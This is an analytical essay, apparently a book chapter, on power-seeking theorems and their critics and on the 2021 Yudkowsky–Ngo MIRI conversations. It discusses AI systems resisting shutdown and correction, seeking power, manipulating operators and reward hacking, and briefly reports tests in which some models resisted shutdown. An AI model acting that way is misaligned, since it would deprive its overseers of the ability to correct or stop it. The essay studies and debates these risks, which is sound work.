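The theorems show that self-preservation can be optimal without a built-in drive for it, which settles the 2019 question of whether it needs an instinct. The proofs don't rely on instinct, emotion or evolutionary history, and the optimal robot still avoids the Off state for most objectives. Russell's coffee robot example had already shown this for one objective, and LeCun had more or less granted it. The theorems extend the result to most objectives in a large class of environments.

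The result is not true by definition either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of random objectives and a detour for the rest. This can happen because power is an average, which a few objectives that gain a lot can raise, while the share of objectives that favour an action ignores how much each one gains.

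### Nobody draws objectives at random

LeCun had asked who would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine a bad objective. A count over all possible objectives includes many that no designer would choose. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls this *designer neutrality* in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, and a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Thorstad writes that the claim that choosing a good objective is hard needs a separate argument.

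*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the point further. Suppose the designers have given Off a reward of 9 and the rooms rewards of 5, 2 and 1. The robot will switch itself off, because it acts on the rewards it actually has. Eighteen of the 24 possible assignments of these rewards would make it do otherwise, but that count matters only if the designers could easily have ended up with a different assignment.

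Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would be a robber, but it does not follow that he was lucky not to be one. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added to his options, most ways of reassigning the values favour a crime. Adding them hardly changes the chance that he would have turned out a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign these values at random.

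I think this objection is right about the theorems, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that some reassignments of reward may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good objective. They reply that it may still be hard to find an objective that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The two sides therefore agree about what the theorems cover but disagree about how reliably training instils the intended values.

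Evidence that trained agents do things their designers did not intend comes from experiments rather than proofs. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value collecting keys and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. He accepts that such errors will continue to some degree but thinks they are far too small to suggest a machine that would overthrow humanity, and many come from very simple systems.

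Thorstad also put a scenario of Russell's to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. He asked whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that designers no longer have to spell out every exception, as LeCun's critics feared in 2019 that they would, but weaker evidence of how a model would act. Thorstad distinguishes understanding that something is wrong from being motivated not to do it, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is mainly evidence of understanding.

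### What counts as an option

The robot at the fork avoided Off because Off was one state and the hallway led to three, but the modeller chose those numbers. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the fork example, it contains the highest of the twelve rewards for three quarters of random objectives. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown then implies that most robots will choose Dreamland.

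If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy fix: they can offer every machine a Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behavior to begin with. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. So do I, but it doesn't help him against Russell. An agent whose objective concerns the outside world, such as delivering coffee, would give every state in Dreamland the same low value as Off, so Russell's argument works for that objective without counting states.

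The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks a related question about an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Biases appear in other kinds of decision, and Gallow finds three of them:

- She is somewhat likelier to choose acts that leave less to chance.
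- In many decisions she is likelier to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She is likelier to make choices that allow her more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, which make up most of Bostrom's list of convergent aims.

The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes is close to the hallway result. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so a random Sia will very probably wait. Gallow then changes the game so that Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The same bias now makes her likely to pull the trigger. Most real situations are not like this, since staying alive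 usually brings more choices. Gallow's point is that a liking for options differs from a liking for survival, because whether it keeps her alive depends on the decision she faces.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney also draws objectives at random, yet he finds some support for survival as a convergent aim. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other position allows, and some others. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which he supposes leads to the same outcomes as being dead. Survival therefore adds to the possibilities the agent would have if dead, and an agent with random objectives is more likely to choose it than not.

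Gallow and Tarsney seem to contradict each other largely because they mean different things by "outcome". Gallow's outcomes include which choice Sia made, so Sia may care about *how* a result came about, and doing nothing is then never quite the same as being dead. Tarsney's agent cares only about the results. A coffee robot that counts cups fits Tarsney's description. A machine that also values obeying the person at the switch fits Gallow's, and LeCun's safeguard terms were an attempt to build such a machine. Once "outcome" has one meaning, much of the disagreement goes away, and the remaining question is which kind of objective real systems will have.

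Even the claim that rational agents would preserve their goals is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's goals, does not require an agent to keep the goals it has.

### How much power

Bostrom argues that because things like resources would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both question that inference. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

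Thorstad then adds a third and much stronger claim, that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the case for existential risk needs this claim. The weaker claims can be true without it, but because "power-seeking" can refer to any of the three, a sceptic who denies only the strongest can easily seem to be denying the weakest.

The theorems leave open when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they call this an extrapolation and say that nobody yet understands the question formally. Their measure of power also covers harmless cases, since an agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is better placed to save them. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so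 deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can be both complete and reliable as a guide to what a random agent will choose. His proof uses a choice that is easy to follow with four possible outcomes. In one position an agent can rule out any outcome it likes, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the rest at 1/6 each. Score a perfect outcome as 1 and a worthless one as 0, and the expected results are:

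| The agent's objective | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes perfect, one worthless | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome perfect, three worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to satisfy want protection from the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to satisfy want help reaching the best one. Without knowing which kind is more common, nobody can say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

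The gap matters less as the available power approaches the maximum. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty does at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. The theory predicts little about a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and trying for it is dangerous.

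This turns Zador's objection about retaliation into the clearer question of whether any future system will have a realistic chance of near-total control. Tarsney does not answer that question or defend the view that alignment is hard, and he allows that real systems may have values that make power unattractive to them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a milder version of Thorstad's worry. A state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They are sympathetic to this point and say that the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines another undefined word, "promote". Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of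 what it is to promote a goal, and he argues that the leading accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

### Optimal agents and trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems all concern optimal behaviour in finite models. They acknowledge this and add that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Thorstad calls his objection to this step the *wise fool* problem. The agent in the argument is wise enough to defeat humanity, but the model represents its mind with the tools of simple reinforcement learning (training by reward), which psychologists consider inadequate even for people. He warns against confusing what a system's trainers reward with what the system comes to pursue.

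In a later note on his own earlier work, Turner wrote that treating reward functions as specifying a system's goals is a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. He described reward as closer to a setting that controls how strongly each training example changes the system. If so, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the share of trained systems that will try to avoid it. This is close to LeCun's 2019 distinction between training a system on an objective and building one that pursues it. Turner's caution deserves weight because it limits the use of his own theorem.

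The theorem's gap does not show that trained systems are safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents Turner's result as a formal statement of instrumental convergence but relies on a separate argument about training. Training rewards useful results, and seeking power often helps produce them. Trainers who punish the power-seeking they notice may end up rewarding systems that do it discreetly or where nobody is watching. Whether training works this way is an empirical question, like LeCun and Bengio's disagreement over systems that learn to exploit their overseers. The 2025 and 2026 tests in which some models resisted shutdown are direct evidence about learned behaviour, but researchers still dispute whether unclear instructions explain the results.

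## The 2021 chat logs on goals, consequences and how hard alignment is

Turner's theorems concern agents that already plan perfectly. They don't show whether engineers will need such agents, or whether machines that answer questions and draw up plans without any aims of their own would be enough. In the autumn of 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both took AI risk seriously, argued about this for a month. Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the subject for some twenty years, thought that aligning a powerful AI was extremely difficult and that humanity was on course to fail. Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but hoped that weaker AIs would do most of that work first.

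The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, set up private channels on the chat service Discord and invited people from other organisations to join. Ngo and Yudkowsky chatted in sessions of about four hours, while others read along and sometimes commented. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, facilitated by calling breaks, suggesting possible cruxes and asking for paraphrases. Between sessions Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the summaries phrase by phrase.

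Bensinger later collected the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. He and his helpers had edited them lightly, fixing typos, moving some messages for clarity and removing a few names. The series also includes Yudkowsky's argument with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will become powerful. MIRI was not a neutral host, since Soares shared Yudkowsky's view and said so. But Ngo thanked Soares for well-timed interventions, and anyone can check Soares's account of the argument against the messages.

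### An act that would end the danger

Yudkowsky began from a scenario in which some group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. The technology can then be scaled to dangerously superhuman levels. At best, only a few groups have it for the first three months to two years. After that, so many people have it that somebody turns up its power and destroys the world. A *pivotal act* is something one of the first groups does with its AGI to prevent this.

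His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He used the example only to show how much power he had in mind. He did not propose doing it, and he thought it was not the easiest such act to do safely.

Ngo suggested a different act, having AI make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both were more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Ngo called this a crux for him. He later suggested two more acts. AI might monitor AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without suspecting each other of racing, or it might provide strong enough evidence of the danger to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky thought that any politically feasible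 monitoring would be too weak, and that producing arguments that compelling amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

The two men agreed on what "pivotal act" meant but differed over which acts would be enough. Ngo also objected that the term "builds in doom by default", because using it means assuming that a few people must save the world with one decisive move. If the dangers of AI grow gradually and governments respond as they appear, nobody needs such a move. Ngo agreed to use the term for the sake of the discussion, so this assumption went largely unexamined in the first two sessions.

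Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, describes Ngo's view that the United States and China could keep other countries from taking the lead in AI with about as much competence as it takes to ban chemical or biological weapons. Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that the great powers signed the biological weapons treaty without any means of verification because they cared little about such weapons, whereas verification of nuclear and chemical weapons had worked. Yudkowsky accepted that nuclear control had gone surprisingly well, but he said AI was different. He compared it to a bomb that pours out gold as you turn it up, until it passes some unlabelled point and ignites the atmosphere. Ngo agreed that AI would be harder to control because it is so much more useful. He ended the October session by saying that he needed to work out concrete plans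 for governance, which would take a long time.

### What "consequentialism" meant

In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that whether an act is right depends on its results. Yudkowsky used the word to mean, roughly, choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes. A reader of the published log asked where this use came from, and another traced it to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, he contrasted animals, which mostly have to wait and see what an action leads to, with humans, who can work it out beforehand.

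Ngo asked where the idea was located in a cat, and suggested that it might lie between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that evolution shaped the cat's brain and each missed mouse changes it slightly in many places, so the cat can aim reliably at mice although no single part of its brain is searching for a way to catch them. Ngo then asked whether writing a poem while planning only a few words ahead would count as a search.

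Yudkowsky advised him to stop looking at the process. He often asked people to imagine a time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to the most paperclips, the time machine will output instructions for building them. The danger comes from facts about what leads to paperclips, so explaining it doesn't require saying that the time machine wants anything.

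In his written summary of the second session, Ngo defined a consequentialist more narrowly, as something that has problem-solving skills *and* uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals. An AI that works out the best plan for an imaginary situation does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. Soares summed up Yudkowsky's sense in a document of his own: "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition".

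Yudkowsky was therefore using "consequentialist" to describe plans, while Ngo was using it to describe agents. The difference matters most in their best-known exchange. Ngo remarked that the part of the brain that recognises objects isn't pursuing any outcome, and asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it puts out. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". This is true by definition in Yudkowsky's sense, because a plan is a path to an outcome, and anything that reliably finds good plans is selecting for outcomes. But Ngo's question is sensible if the word describes agents, since a system might find such plans without using them to get something for itself.

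Ngo then described his system without relying on the word. He imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation it isn't in and returns a plan that would work there, and suggested that this differs from an agent trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was a coherent thing to build and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it.

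This is an example of the method of elimination, though neither man called it that. Once they set the word aside, they agreed that producing plans and pursuing outcomes are different, but disagreed about how much that difference improves safety.

### Plans without a planner who wants anything

Yudkowsky thought that restricting a planner to hypothetical situations would make it only slightly safer. If someone described the actual world to it as its next hypothetical, he argued, it would become the dangerous system, with no change to its internals. He said the two systems differed by one line of code.

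Soares objected, on behalf of other listeners, that the planner only writes plans and somebody else has to carry them out. Yudkowsky did not think this helped much when the plan was hard to find. He could write a perfectly safe program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, but it would be safe because it had done none of the work of finding a plan. A working plan that humans could not have thought of has to deal with many complications that its readers don't understand. If a superintelligence designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to build, it makes little difference whether the computer sends them directly or a person retypes them into an email.

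Soares gave the best-developed version of this argument, which starts from what Yudkowsky called *coherence*. Someone who buys a thing for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple and gained nothing. A plan full of such steps defeats itself. In an analogy that Yudkowsky called good, Soares compared a plan whose steps all work together to a laser, whose photons all travel in one direction. He argued that only such a plan can steer events towards a narrow, distant target, and that it must overcome obstacles to do so, as a laser would have to refocus in fog and correct for mirrors in its path. But shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting a mirror in the way. People want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create themselves, which Soares considered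 a very unnatural thing to ask for.

The analogy extends Russell's point about the coffee robot from agents to plans. A plan that gets the coffee delivered whatever happens has to deal with the person at the off switch, whether or not the thing that wrote the plan cares about coffee. But a good plan need not resist the people who built the planner, since the planner could in principle treat their wishes as part of the target. Yudkowsky doubted that this could be made to work because MIRI had once had a roomful of people spend several days trying to describe a system that would let them shut it down without manipulating their decision, and he said that every proposal failed. That is evidence that the problem is hard, though it comes from a small group who largely shared his assumptions.

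Ngo argued that AI training differs from human evolution. Human brains evolved in bodies that had to survive, among rivals, in societies that rewarded the pursuit of power, and evolution hardly selected for science. Training a network on mathematics or scientific questions selects mainly for scientific ability and much less for seeking power, so he thought a machine with Einstein's ability in science should be much easier to build than one with an equal ability to take over the world. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already seemed to him to know a lot while hardly pursuing goals. He imagined an AI scientist trained only on experiments lasting hours or days. It might understand the results brilliantly but lose track of the project after a week, because its training had never rewarded a long memory.

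Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but could not, with a few changes, drive blue ones. An engineer can perhaps make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still have the ability. Similarly, he argued, natural selection favoured people who were good at chipping stone handaxes and outwitting others, and the resulting abilities also let humans build nuclear power stations, though nobody had been selected for building them.

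Ngo explained this human versatility in a way that would not apply to machines. Genes can pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to relearn nearly everything their parents knew, which favours general learning ability. Yudkowsky agreed that this *genomic bottleneck* was a valid reason why humans generalise so widely. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo added that chimpanzees had no accumulating culture in which general intelligence would have helped them develop technology, and that our ancestors gained suddenly when such a culture appeared. AI systems learn from human language from the beginning, so later systems should not get a large gain from that source. If he is right, the jump from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence that machines will make a similar jump.

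They agreed about mathematics more than one might expect. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a superhuman theorem-prover could exist without being much of an agent. If a machine-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. He gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems:

- People have to judge the results, since no program can check them mechanically.
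- The AI must form hypotheses about the real world, and so must model it.
- It must often design experiments, which means searching for actions whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another.

Ngo thought the last two were matters of degree. A file of measurements from a particle collider is very different from what a creature sees and hears while moving through the world, and an AI might need only a little causal influence to do good science. Yudkowsky accepted that it would be safer for an AI to analyse data from experiments it had not influenced, but he could not see any pivotal act that needed only that.

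Ngo also asked whether training could lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of nanomachines that spends 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators is lethal. For example, if the design takes the equivalent of a thousand hours of thought, 1% is ten hours, which is long enough to finish a plan to kill them. The share would have to be so small that the system never finishes such a plan. Neither man had evidence about how small training could make that share.

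Yudkowsky named one thing that might change his mind. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins without being dangerous. He said that if designing useful nanomachines posed the same kind of mental challenge as predicting protein shapes, perhaps people could safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold. He did not believe the condition held, but it gives the two sides a specific question to debate, which is whether the science that matters is more like protein folding or more like running a research programme.

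### "Deep" and "shallow" thinking

That question depends on the distinction between *shallow* and *deep* patterns, which Yudkowsky had relied on since the first session. He thought that GPT-3 worked by combining vast numbers of memorised shallow patterns, while humans have deep ones that they can apply to problems unlike any they have met. He expected deep patterns to come with the dangerous kind of planning. Ngo wanted to know how to tell deep patterns from shallow ones.

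An early attempt at a test was to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky began to give the example of a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, then admitted that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown these two tasks to be awkwardly close together.

On 4 October Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a better test. Ngo proposed giving a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking both that person and GPT-3 what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that this was unfair to the human, because GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said the right experiment would be to pay someone to spend a year learning, with an editor's help, to rearrange economics sentences convincingly without understanding them.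 Ngo then imagined a later model that could hold a reasonable position in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said a system could do this without being able to do science, as long as it had read the arguments somewhere.

One possible test was a well-reviewed scientific paper, but Yudkowsky did not trust the reviewers. He recalled a case in which MIT students had got computer-generated nonsense accepted. Ngo said this position wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which the two made opposing predictions.

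Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable and correct science papers, and a little less sure about GPT-5. He could imagine being wrong if a machine could be a skilled scientist by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. But he said that if a machine did good science, he would first ask whether its shallow patterns had added up to something deep.

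That last question is a weak point in Yudkowsky's position. If success in science is the evidence that a system thinks deeply, then "science needs deep thought" is true by definition and gives us no evidence about danger. The claim needs an independent test of depth. Yudkowsky came close to giving one when he asked why a system powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would not also notice that the world contains humans and itself. That can be checked, at least in principle. A system that made original discoveries but reasoned poorly about people and its own situation would count against Yudkowsky, while one that learned to reason about them without being trained to would count against Ngo.

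Ngo predicted that machines would master mathematics by shallow means, as they had mastered Go, and Yudkowsky said he had the same sense that mathematics was shallower than science. Both therefore roughly expected further success in mathematics, so that success would not favor either view.

Ngo's view shifted most when he asked what inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to, among other things, give up generalisations that had guided all its earlier answers, find new ways to represent the questions, and work out which questions to ask. It would have to do this in unfamiliar areas where simulating a billion training examples isn't feasible. Ngo suggested that early car engines had not depended much on deep principles. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines had not worked until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted this, perhaps too quickly,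 since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of heat engines.

Ngo then conceded that thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view that general intelligence would bring a sharp change. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with weaker systems. But he wondered how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

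Soares ended the session by naming two cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and in particular whether harmless systems would quickly become frightening once they acquired it. The second was how easily politics and harmless systems could end the period of danger without deep generality.

### Exercises or definitions

Much of the frustration in the logs came from a disagreement about how people learn abstract ideas. Yudkowsky believed that he could not teach "consequentialism" by defining it. He compared learning it to learning arithmetic, where some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and grasp the general rule at once, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He remembered thinking as a child that some clever way of counting might make 3 and 5 add up to 7. He thought most people had not done enough exercises to recognise consequentialism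 wherever it appears, and he hadn't found the right exercises to give them. When he talked them out of one design for a safe planner, they invented a more complicated one, like inventors of perpetual motion machines.

Ngo offered to set his scepticism aside and learn, but he also thought Yudkowsky's argument put too much trust in one very general abstraction. He saw the same mistake in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, where Yudkowsky had stressed AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI had since advanced a great deal without doing so. But he answered that Ngo's doubts might be how it feels from the inside "to not get an abstraction". He could be right, but he could say the same to any critic, including one who had understood the idea and found a fault in it.

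After MIRI published the session of 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in the comments, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces that exchange at its start. Ngo had been asking for advance predictions that the theory of consequentialism had got right. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard. Astronomers could test Newton's theory of gravity by finding Neptune because it is a claim about the world, but he saw consequentialism as closer to probability theory, which is more like mathematics and isn't judged by such discoveries. He thought the proper question was how we know that real systems come close to the abstraction.

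Ngo said he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense, since Yudkowsky had it in his head and Ngo did not. To Ngo, being told by Yudkowsky that something followed from consequentialism was like being told by the investor George Soros that it followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets. Predictions interested Ngo for the same reason as bets, because they help separate a real idea from a suggestive metaphor. He placed evolution between gravity and probability, as a sound idea that people easily misuse when they apply it to something like culture.

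Ngo has the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky is right that mathematics doesn't need experimental support, but "real AI systems will resemble this piece of mathematics" is a claim about the world, and he was asking people to plan around it. He could have met Ngo's request without any new theory by saying beforehand what a poor resemblance would look like. Issawiki records one prediction from the September session, in which Yudkowsky gave the ability to copy and paste strawberries as the least impressive technology that his model rules out before the end of the world. His answer is honest, but so extreme that ordinary progress in AI would hardly test it. The wiki's writer found the session frustrating because the two men spent so long on principles of reasoning and Ngo seldom stated his own opinions.

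Yudkowsky also made a good objection to the optimists' method. In November he argued that they stay optimistic by keeping their descriptions abstract. For example, when asked how powerful "an AGI that just helps humans" would be, an optimist pictures it handing over recipes for nanotechnology. When asked whether it is safe, the same optimist pictures it giving a mathematician a hint. The phrase refers to a different system in each answer. Anyone can check for this by describing one particular system and asking both questions about it. The check also applies to Yudkowsky's use of "consequentialist", which covers a cat, a human, a plan and a time machine. A claim that is plainly true of the time machine may not be true of a machine that drafts research proposals.

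### Shah's summary

Restating an opponent's view in words that the opponent accepts is a good test of whether a dispute is still partly verbal. Yudkowsky knew that summaries would reach more people than the logs, and he asked readers not to write that his "main" argument was this or that. He had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions, and he would have told somebody else different things. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who edited the Alignment Newsletter, sent a draft summary to both men on 6 November. He gave Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

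1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and then either it destroys the world or somebody uses it for a pivotal act.
2. Both outcomes require plans with enormous effects. The simplest way to get such plans is to forecast consequences, look for obstacles and search for ways round them, which is what "consequentialist" means here.
3. Developers select systems for impressive results, which will eventually produce this kind of reasoning but does not determine what it aims at. Most aims would lead an AI to seek survival and power, so we should expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the aims.
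4. None of the remedies that people have proposed seems to prevent this.

The draft began by calling this Yudkowsky's "main argument", and he objected again. Shah accepted the correction but asked whether the argument was one of several independent reasons for pessimism, or whether refuting it would greatly change Yudkowsky's view. In other words, he was asking whether it was a crux, which readers need to know to judge how much an objection to it matters.

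Yudkowsky also rejected the ending of the third step, because it implied that constraining the aims was the only way out. He asked Shah to write instead that we should expect catastrophe "by default". He had corrected Ngo's summaries in the same way. Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", and Yudkowsky insisted that they were only not on course to be. Both summarisers had made him sound more fatalistic than he was, because he was describing where current efforts led and did not claim that failure was inevitable.

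Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's use of "plausible". Shah had written that Yudkowsky found it plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans, and Yudkowsky said that it was not plausible at all. Shah explained that he had taken the word from the September log, where Yudkowsky had called a similar idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles", meaning that it was more plausible than other miracles but still a miracle. Shah proposed saying instead that any AI that helps enough with alignment research to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

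Shah had also attributed to Yudkowsky the view that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal. Yudkowsky said he would never put it that way, and that if somebody got stuck on "agent" he would tell them to try to talk without the word, which is Chalmers's remedy.

Ngo also had corrections. He meant every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including quite general systems that only answer questions, and not just "narrow" AI. He also thought weaker AI might still destroy the world, because plenty of people would be willing to use it for things that could. Although Shah was an expert who had read the logs closely, his draft needed changes from both men, and he published a revised version in the newsletter.

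Shah's opinion is the best evidence that the argument over consequentialism was not just about a word. He accepted Yudkowsky's sense of the word and said he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with enormous effects require it and that people will build systems that produce such plans. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. First, he thought partial remedies might postpone the danger for long enough. For example, a system that only states its plans can cause extinction only if a plan is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Second, he thought consequentialist reasoning is dangerous only when its goal is bad, and he saw a significant chance that the goal would be good enough without much special effort. Third, he expected some cooperation to avoid the riskiest projects. He also expected AI's patterns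 to deepen gradually, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

### Why skill might spread further than good aims

Shah's claim about aims raised a question that he and Yudkowsky went on to discuss. MIRI describes their log as a discussion of why alignment *generalises* (carries over from training to new situations) less readily than capabilities.

The September logs already contain the reasoning behind that worry. Soares argued that almost any training will push a system towards true beliefs and coherent plans, because these help with nearly every task. But the mathematics of coherence does not determine what the plans aim at, which he compared to the direction a laser points. Yudkowsky's evidence was that natural selection favoured genes that spread but did not produce humans who care about spreading their genes. In his view, optimising hard for one thing tends to produce a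 desire for whatever accompanied it at the time. People wanted sex, for instance, which used to lead reliably to children, and after contraception arrived they still wanted it but had fewer children. Their intelligence, however, kept working in the new conditions. A false belief tends to cause failures that a capable system can notice and correct, but a system that successfully pursues the wrong aim gets no such signal.

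Ngo responded to the evolutionary example by arguing that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it. An AI that learns from people can have a concept of obedience, and training that rewards obedience might make it about as strong in the AI as the survival instinct is in us. He admitted that people override that instinct, but thought obedience that strong would be a good starting point. Yudkowsky considered obedience much harder to instil than a love of paperclips. He argued that a simple goal can guide a capable agent through complicated circumstances, while a rulebook would need a vast number of entries to do the same. Ngo agreed about the rules and withdrew a broader claim about rule-following minds, calling it "far too general".

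Obedience can be a simple goal, such as "do what she would want", that a capable agent could apply in complicated circumstances, so comparing it to regulations does not settle whether training can instil it. The participants put the subject off until the next session, which Ngo decided to open with a different topic. Shah's claim that aims may turn out good enough needs an account of which aims training produces.

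### What Ngo did afterwards, and who was in the room

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo in March about his conversations with Yudkowsky, and returned to the nature of intelligence and what selection pressures produce. Ngo's later report, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, is the clearest sign of how he came to see the matter. He wrote there that AGIs seemed likely by default to end up with goals that people do not want, and that earlier presentations of the argument, including his own in 2020, had mainly relied on abstract principles. His conclusion was much nearer to Yudkowsky's than his tone in the logs might suggest, but he based it on how training works, which is closer to the kind of argument he had asked Yudkowsky for. The report doesn't show that the conversations changed his mind, since he had argued that AI was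 dangerous before they began.

Chat logs preserve failures that a finished essay would leave out. Yudkowsky tried to explain one idea with search functions, cats, time machines, apples and lasers, and said that most readers had not understood the time machine. Ngo proposed tests and dropped them when they did not distinguish the two views. Readers can also see where a claim changed under pressure, as when Yudkowsky went from talking about "nonwet water" to describing a planner that would be somewhat safer. Both men were typing quickly, late at night in Ngo's case, so a missing reply may mean only that somebody was tired.

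The participants were few, and nearly all of them thought that AI might kill everyone. They knew one another's vocabulary and often one another's earlier writing, so they didn't have to start with whether machines could be dangerous at all, which had taken up much of the Facebook thread. But the questions their disagreements depended on were also those of one community. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he explained that he talked so often about consequentialism because the people around him got stuck there, and that he would have been explaining different things if LeCun had been running their movement.

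## How a dispute over slow and fast takeoff was turned into forecasts

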